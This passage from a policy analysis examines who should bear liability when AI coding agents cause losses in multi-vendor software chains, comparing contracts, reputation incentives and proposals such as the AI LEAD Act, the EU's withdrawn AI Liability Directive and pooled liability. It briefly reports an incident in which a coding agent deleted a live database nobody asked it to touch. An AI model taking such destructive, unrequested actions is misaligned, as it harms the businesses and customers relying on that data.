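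G is also a choice, because somebody at the integrator decided how many agents to run and how many reviewers to employ, and that person could have known that six minutes was too little. Romanchuk and Bondar's own solutions depend on such decisions. A company can limit the number of changes, make somebody responsible for a whole batch or system, or let the system deploy code by itself and accept liability as an organisation. The engineer may have lacked the capacity to approve the migration properly, but the integrator is still liable to the client for approving it.

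Even before coding agents, research showed that a reviewer's approval meant less than many people assumed. Farrag and Saber summarise a study of 570 review comments at Microsoft, of which only 14% were about possible defects, while 29% were about general improvements to the code. Research on three open-source projects found more defects after release in components whose changes had received little discussion. Hurried review may have caused those defects, but the components may also have been harder to get right.

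These studies do not test whether programmers feel less responsible for code that an AI wrote. Programmers might review such code less carefully because they see the agent as the author, or more carefully because they distrust it. An experiment could give reviewers the same faulty change, tell a randomly chosen half that a coding agent wrote it, and compare how long each group spends and how many in each find the fault. It should separately vary the number of changes each reviewer receives. If that number has more effect than the label, reminding engineers that they are accountable will achieve less than giving them fewer changes to review.

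### Reputation, repeat business and being on call

Companies often take precautions that fear of a lawsuit alone would not prompt, as Railway did after the PocketOS deletion. Doctors are a better-studied example. According to Currie and MacLeod, American doctors seldom pay much towards malpractice claims themselves, because claims rarely exceed their insurance and their premiums do not depend on their individual records.

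Doctors still fear being sued, partly because the government keeps a national database of malpractice payments made on their behalf, which hospitals can search before giving them work. Liability therefore affects doctors' behaviour through reputation as well as money. Clients of software vendors have no comparable register of failed migrations, and most settlements are confidential, so a vendor's next client may never hear about an earlier failure.

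Repeat business gives the managed-services firm a more immediate reason to take care. Its annual fee is $1.2m. If a fifth of that is profit and a serious failure would lose it five more years of the contract, it would forgo $1.2m in profit. Together with the $0.75m it would owe the client, this raises its yearly saving from the restore tests to $39,000. That is more than twice the saving from liability alone, but well short of the $100,000 needed for the tests to pay. To reach that amount, the failure would have to lose the firm about four such contracts, which is plausible only if other clients learn what happened and whose fault it was.

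A failure may damage the reputation of a company other than the one best placed to prevent it. Headlines about PocketOS prominently named Claude, the best-known name in the chain, although the missing delay was in Railway's system. A large model provider may therefore lose more through damage to its reputation than it would owe under its contracts, which could help explain why providers invest in safety even when their liability caps are low. But this incentive is strongest for failures that make the news, and a script that quietly corrupts a few hundred records might never be reported.

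On-call duty gives engineers some incentive to avoid poor code, because they may be woken at night when it fails. This incentive works best when those who wrote or approved the change are also the ones on call. In a multi-vendor chain, the integrator's engineer may have moved to another project while the managed-services firm's technician deals with the alarm. The client could require the integrator to share on-call duty for the first month after a release. Even then, faults that set off no alarm would be easy to ignore, and tired engineers may make new mistakes during repairs.

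Competition on safeguards works when customers can see what they are buying. A customer can check whether a hosting company offers a 48-hour delay before deletion, and can switch to one that does. Comparing how often two models would delete something is much harder. Laufer and colleagues assume that safer products earn more, but a supplier that invests in an improvement customers cannot see may only become more expensive than its rivals. If customers reward speed instead, competition will push suppliers towards more changes and less time to review each one.

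These forces can supplement liability, but they depend on somebody noticing the failure and tracing it to the right company. They are weakest for rare and complicated failures, where dividing the loss also most reduces the incentive to take care.

### Shared responsibility and unclear responsibility

Companies can share responsibility for a loss and still each know exactly what they have to do. The managed-services firm would still owe only $0.75m after a failure, but its contract could require it to restore a backup every month as a test and report the result to the client. The client could pay for the tests, withhold payment when a result did not arrive, and change suppliers if this kept happening. The firm's small share of the loss would then matter much less to its incentive to prevent failures.

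If neither contract mentions restore tests, each firm may assume that the other runs them. Suppose the managed-services firm is liable for the whole $10m but thinks there is a 70% chance that the integrator has already tested the backups. Its own test then seems useful only in the other 30% of cases, so the expected saving falls from $200,000 to $60,000. The firm would skip a test that costs $100,000, even with full liability. If the integrator reasons the same way, nobody tests the backups.

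Raising liability would be a clumsy way to solve that problem. At the same 70%, the tests would seem worth paying for only if the firm faced a loss of almost $17m. A one-line duty in the contract would remove the mistaken belief at almost no cost.

A clear duty can still fail if nobody can tell whether the company performed it. The coding tools that Farrag and Saber studied have no documented record of whether a user checked the code, so an integrator with a clear duty to review it may behave much like one with an unclear duty, since either can skip the review unnoticed. Restore tests are easier to enforce because the client can ask for the restored database and count the records.

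Assigning responsibility clearly also has limits, because the companies can assign only the checks they think of and may not foresee a danger that appears only when their systems interact. They could make one company responsible for looking for such dangers, but it would need access to the others' systems and enough time to examine them. If a client gave this job to an engineer who already reviews 60 changes a day, the contract would name someone responsible, but the client would gain very little protection.

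## Proposals to change who is liable

A contract clause can give a supplier a clear duty to test backups, but it binds only the companies that sign the contract. Legislators, campaigners and scholars have proposed rules that would bind everyone. The proposals differ on who pays, what standard of liability applies, how to divide liability, whether a contract can waive the rule, and whether business losses are covered. Most were written with injured people or catastrophes in mind, so several would do little for the client in the worked case.

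### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would create a federal product liability law for AI. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025. A claimant could hold an AI system's developer liable by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty, or a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be strictly liable for such a defect, even to people who had bought nothing from it.

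The client in the worked case has no contract with the model provider, and the economic loss rule probably blocks a negligence claim. The bill would remove both obstacles, since it counts "financial or reputational injury" as harm, but the client could not use it because its enforcement section lets only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general sue. This restriction may be a drafting error, because the bill's definition of a claimant includes companies and the headings of its liability sections refer to "harm to business or consumer".

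Even if Congress let companies sue, the client might struggle to win. In a design claim, the client would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the risk. If an agent deletes a live database without asking, the obvious alternative is an agent that must ask first. A design that would have stopped a model from writing one faulty migration is much harder to describe.

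The bill would also direct the claim at the provider, which has the smallest share of the fault, at 5%. The integrator is a "deployer", a company that uses or operates an AI system, and deployers are liable as developers only if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it. If the provider was in court and able to pay, the judge would have to dismiss the integrator on request. The provider would then face this claim alone, although the client could still sue the integrator under their contract.

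If the provider was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the integrator could be held liable in its place. That would make it riskier for the integrator to use a free model from an obscure foreign developer. The integrator might also be a developer itself, because the bill's definition of an AI system includes software that facilitates decisions by "algorithmic or computational methods (whether dynamic or static)", which could cover an ordinary booking system.

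Where developer and deployer both contributed to the harm, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" it caused. Joint and several liability normally makes each party liable for the whole harm, which conflicts with limiting liability to a portion, so a court would have to decide which to follow.

The clause on contracts could matter most to the integrator. A term in a developer's contract with a deployer would be unenforceable if it waives a right or "unreasonably limits liability" under the bill or state law. In the worked case, the provider's share of the repair and refund costs is $150,000, but its contract caps its liability at $40,000. The integrator could challenge that cap as unreasonable, though it would still need a valid claim under state law.

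The Senate Judiciary Committee published endorsements of the bill from the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm that sues technology companies for families. Both would gain work from the bill, but the harm that concerns them is real, and the bill's findings mention teenagers who died after a chatbot exploited them. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argued that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

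Small developers object that the bill exempts neither them nor open-source projects. Before publishing a free model for Americans to use, a programmer abroad would have to appoint an agent living permanently in the United States to receive legal papers. National Law Review also questions whether it is fair to apply the bill to harm that happened before it became law.

In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's bill tracker still listed the AI LEAD Act only as introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Durbin, who did not seek re-election, leaves the Senate the same day, so Hawley would need a new partner to reintroduce it.

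### Drafts from the House

The SAFE AI Act, which is at an earlier stage, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) released an outline on 19 November 2026. By 4 December the bill was a discussion draft, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The sponsors put more weight on regulation than on lawsuits. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) highlights safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but does not mention private claims. In it, Jacobs argues that no industry should police itself, and Maloy wants outside checks that leave room for state rules. Beyer was still asking experts for comments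 on the text.

Whether the liability rule would help the client depends on what counts as an unintended action. The agent in the worked case wrote the migration it was asked to write, but wrote it badly. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database that nobody had asked it to touch, which is a much clearer example of an unintended action. PocketOS might still not count as a third party, because it was using the tool, but the car-rental firms that lost their bookings probably would.

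Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has drafted the CLAIM Act, a bill solely about liability. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would clarify what developers owe when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue the developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* notes that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, describe many such proposals competing to become the party's approach in the weeks before the midterm elections.

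These drafts revive the idea of making AI developers liable, which state legislators had dropped. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that included such liability. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) listed it among the bill's most controversial provisions and found that three later state bills omitted it and focused on transparency.

### The EU's withdrawn directive

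The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have kept the ordinary rule that a claimant must prove fault, but made this easier. A court could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, and that the AI system's output had caused the damage, the court could have presumed that the breach had led to the output. The company could then have tried to rebut the presumption.

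Unlike the Product Liability Directive, the proposal let companies claim and covered any loss for which national law already allowed compensation. It would still have done little for the client. Its introductory notes excluded damage that followed from a person's assessment of an AI system's advice, on the ground that such damage is no harder to trace than any other, and the integrator's engineer had assessed and approved the script. The proposal would have suited cases where an agent acted without approval better.

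In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew it later that year. Technology companies and some governments had argued that the new product liability rules and the AI Act were enough, and that another law would add cost and confusion. Axel Voss, the German member who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake that would leave victims with 27 different national systems and favour large technology companies.

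As Voss said, the Product Liability Directive leaves a gap, but the proposal would have filled only part of it. National negligence rules would still have determined whether a business could claim for lost profit, and the proposal would not have changed contract claims.

### Strict liability and safe harbours

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever could avoid accidents most cheaply should bear their cost. If that party is strictly liable, it can choose the best precaution itself, and courts do not have to decide what counts as careful code review. But a legislature has to name the party in advance, and the best choice seems to depend on the fault. In the worked case, the integrator looks like the best choice because one trial run would have exposed the fault. When a model repeats the same weakness in thousands of scripts, the model's provider looks like the best choice.

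A model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harms, without proof of negligence or a defect. The institute expects this to make developers fix their models before release. According to the institute's summary, the bill would also void contracts that force others to indemnify such a developer. OpenAI's terms, which make customers cover some third-party claims, would be an obvious target, but a $10m database failure would not meet the bill's definition of a catastrophe.

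The Future of Life Institute's other model bill applies more directly to delivery chains. According to the institute, it treats the developer as the manufacturer of its model and lets courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, with shares that reflect each party's actual contribution. The developer would no longer count as the manufacturer if someone else substantially altered the model. An integrator that only writes instructions for a coding agent has probably not altered the model at all.

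Providers can fairly object that they do not know how customers will use a model. Blycha and colleagues add that strict liability would discourage companies from using agents at all unless they had practical ways to manage and insure the risk.

A safe harbour instead protects companies from liability if they follow set practices. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a bill filed in February, would shield developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could therefore avoid liability for harms caused by mere carelessness. Instead of publishing these documents, it could also qualify by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

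Publishing a protocol is weak evidence of care, and it would not have caught the faulty migration. A safe harbour for integrators could require something more useful, such as a test on a copy of the live database before each migration. Since 2018, a comparable rule in Ohio has given companies a defence against some data breach claims if they follow a recognised security standard.

A safe harbour needs a standard that already exists. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework for AI because its safety evaluations and outside audits depend on methods nobody has yet developed. Restore tests and trial migrations are old and well understood, so a safe harbour for software delivery would be easier to write than one for frontier models. But if the integrator qualified, the client could no longer recover the integrator's half of the loss, however good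 its claim against the others.

### Pools, registers and compulsory insurance

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) argues that people make deliberate choices at every stage of an AI system, from its training objective to its everyday use. Courts could grade each party's responsibility by how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. A company that sets up a system for one purpose would usually bear more responsibility for failures in that use than the company that trained the general model. Hilbert concedes that each party's share of responsibility is hard to prove when several companies build one system.

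Hilbert points to Superfund, the American law on cleaning up polluted land, as one solution. Under that law, companies that contributed to the pollution must prove that they owe only part of the cost. With the same approach, the client would not have to reconstruct what happened inside three other companies. Hilbert also suggests presuming that an AI system was defective when it causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The company could rebut that presumption by showing that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

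Superfund is harsher than Hilbert's short description suggests. A company that cannot show a reasonable basis for dividing the harm can owe the entire cost. In the worked case, every supplier's failing was necessary for the whole loss, so none could show that it had caused only part of it. Superfund has also been expensive to apply. In a 1992 study for the research organisation RAND, Acton and Dixon found that 88% of insurers' spending on Superfund claims went on legal and other transaction costs.

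Hilbert's other precedents are common funds, such as the US fund for vaccine injuries, which is financed by a tax on each dose. About 60% of that fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. Paying without such a finding is valuable when causation is uncertain, but in the worked case the cause is clear and the parties disagree about how much of the loss each should bear. A fund would pay the client quickly, but it would charge careful and careless integrators the same unless the levy reflected their track records.

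Blycha and colleagues propose an independent register that ties each AI system to one or more identified legal persons. Digital legal instruments attached to each entry would set out what the AI system may do, and software would check its actions against those limits as it worked. The responsible person could withdraw the AI system's authority. The register alone would add nothing in the worked case, because everybody knows which companies were involved. The limits on authority could have helped PocketOS if they had covered deleting storage and Railway's system had checked them.

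The scheme has not had a field trial, and Blycha and colleagues list its testing and its basis in legislation as open questions. They also acknowledge the problem of participants who stay outside the scheme. People who run an open model on their own computers could easily avoid it, while a small integrator that complied would have one more system to maintain.

A law that changes only who is liable would do little for clients whose suppliers are too small to pay damages. Compulsory insurance addresses this problem. A legislature could require integrators to hold a minimum amount of cover before they work on important systems. But insurers have been adding AI exclusions, and if none sold the required cover, the rule would in effect bar small firms from this work. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to forbid those exclusions in compulsory policies or provide public cover of last resort. Either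 would raise costs even for integrators that have never had a failure.

### Comparing the proposals

The table puts the same questions to five of the proposals.

| Proposal | Who pays | Standard | How shares are set | Can contracts waive it? | Do business losses count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developer; deployer in some cases | Negligence, broken warranty or defect | Portion of harm each party caused | Not unreasonably | Financial harm counts, but companies cannot sue |
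| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Party at fault | Fault, with easier proof | National law | National law | Where national law allowed |
| Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill | Frontier developer | Strict liability | The law names one party | No | Only for catastrophic harms |
| Illinois SB3444 | Developer outside the safe harbour | Intent, recklessness or failure to publish | No new rule | No new rule | Only for critical harms |
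| Hilbert's Superfund model | Every contributor | Liable unless it proves a smaller share | Each party's own proof | Left open | Left open |

None of the five proposals fits the worked case without changes, so the calculations below adapt three of their designs. They assume that the new law overrides every cap and exclusion the client agreed to, that the client's 20% share of the fault reduces its claim to $8m, and that every party can pay what it owes.

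Under **strict liability for one party**, the named party pays the whole $8m and recovers nothing from the others. The table shows the result when that party is the integrator and when it is the model provider.

Under a **pool**, the three suppliers start out liable for the whole $8m, and each pays less only if it proves a smaller share. If two suppliers have no records, they split the unproven part equally.

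Under a **compulsory lead supplier** rule, the integrator has to hire the managed-services firm itself and answer to the client for the whole service. It pays the client $8m and recovers what it can from the other two suppliers, whose contracts with it still cap their liability at $1.2m and $40,000.

The last two columns use the earlier examples of restore tests, which cost $100,000 a year and cut the annual risk by two percentage points, and a safer model, which costs $5m a year and results in one fewer failure. Payments are in millions of dollars.

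| Rule | Integrator | Managed-services firm | Model provider | Client | Integrator's yearly saving from restore tests | Provider's yearly saving from a safer model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Present contracts | 1.65 | 0.75 | 0 | 7.60 | $33,000 | $0 |
| Strict liability for the integrator | 8.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | $160,000 | $0 |
| Strict liability for the provider | 0 | 0 | 8.00 | 2.00 | $0 | $8m |
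| Pool, all suppliers prove their shares | 5.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | $100,000 | $0.5m |
| Pool, firm and provider lack records | 5.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 | $100,000 | $1.5m |
| Compulsory lead supplier | 6.76 | 1.20 | 0.04 | 2.00 | $135,000 | $40,000 |

Every rule gives the client the same $8m, so the choice between them depends on which precautions each encourages. Strict liability for the provider is the only rule under which the safer model pays for itself. But it gives neither the integrator nor the managed-services firm any reason to test the backups. The provider would gain $160,000 a year from those tests, but it may not know that the client exists.

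It could also make the tool too expensive to sell. If the software had a 5% chance of failing each year, the provider would expect to owe $400,000 a year for this one client, four times the integrator's annual fee. If only one customer in 1,000 had such a failure each year, the provider would expect to owe $8,000, which it could add to its price. Overdeterrence is therefore a serious objection only if failures are common.

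Strict liability for the integrator gives it ample reason to pay for restore tests. But under separate contracts the integrator cannot require the managed-services firm to run them, and the firm, which is no longer liable, saves nothing by testing. The lead-supplier rule is the most likely of the designs in the table to get the backups tested, because the integrator hires the firm and can make the tests a condition of payment.

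Its weakness is that the provider, further up the chain, still owes only $40,000. Government contractors complained to GSA about a similar problem. Small integrators might also be unable to take on a lead role, which would leave clients with fewer, larger suppliers to choose from.

The pool gives each supplier a reason to keep good records, since a provider without logs would pay $1.5m instead of $0.5m. But the managed-services firm, which skipped the restore test, pays $1m less when both companies have lost their records than when both can prove their shares. Splitting the unproven part equally therefore rewards the firm that was more at fault when records are lost. A better rule would let a court presume that a company skipped or failed any check for which it should have a record but does not.

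### Whether businesses can bargain for themselves

All of these calculations assume legal rules that would override contracts the companies signed, and opponents can reasonably ask why the law should do that. The client negotiated with the integrator and could have asked it to cover lost profit. Under strict liability for the integrator, the client's expected loss would fall by $280,000 a year at the same 5% risk, while the integrator's would rise by $317,500. The integrator would try to recover the increase through its fee, so the client might pay more for the protection than it was worth. A client with good insurance could sensibly prefer a cheaper contract without that protection.

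The argument is weaker for the integrator's own contract with the provider, because the integrator has little bargaining power and cannot inspect the model. The AI LEAD Act's ban on "unreasonable" limits might let courts treat the two contracts differently, but it would lead to years of lawsuits over what "unreasonable" means. A statute could avoid some of those lawsuits by barring waivers only for specific promises, such as an advertised block on destructive commands.

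Bargaining does not protect people outside the contracts, such as the client's own customers. In the EU, the Product Liability Directive already protects injured individuals and largely lets companies settle among themselves who bears the cost. Extending that approach to the financial losses of small businesses would protect firms like the car-rental companies that depended on PocketOS, while still letting the client and its suppliers negotiate.
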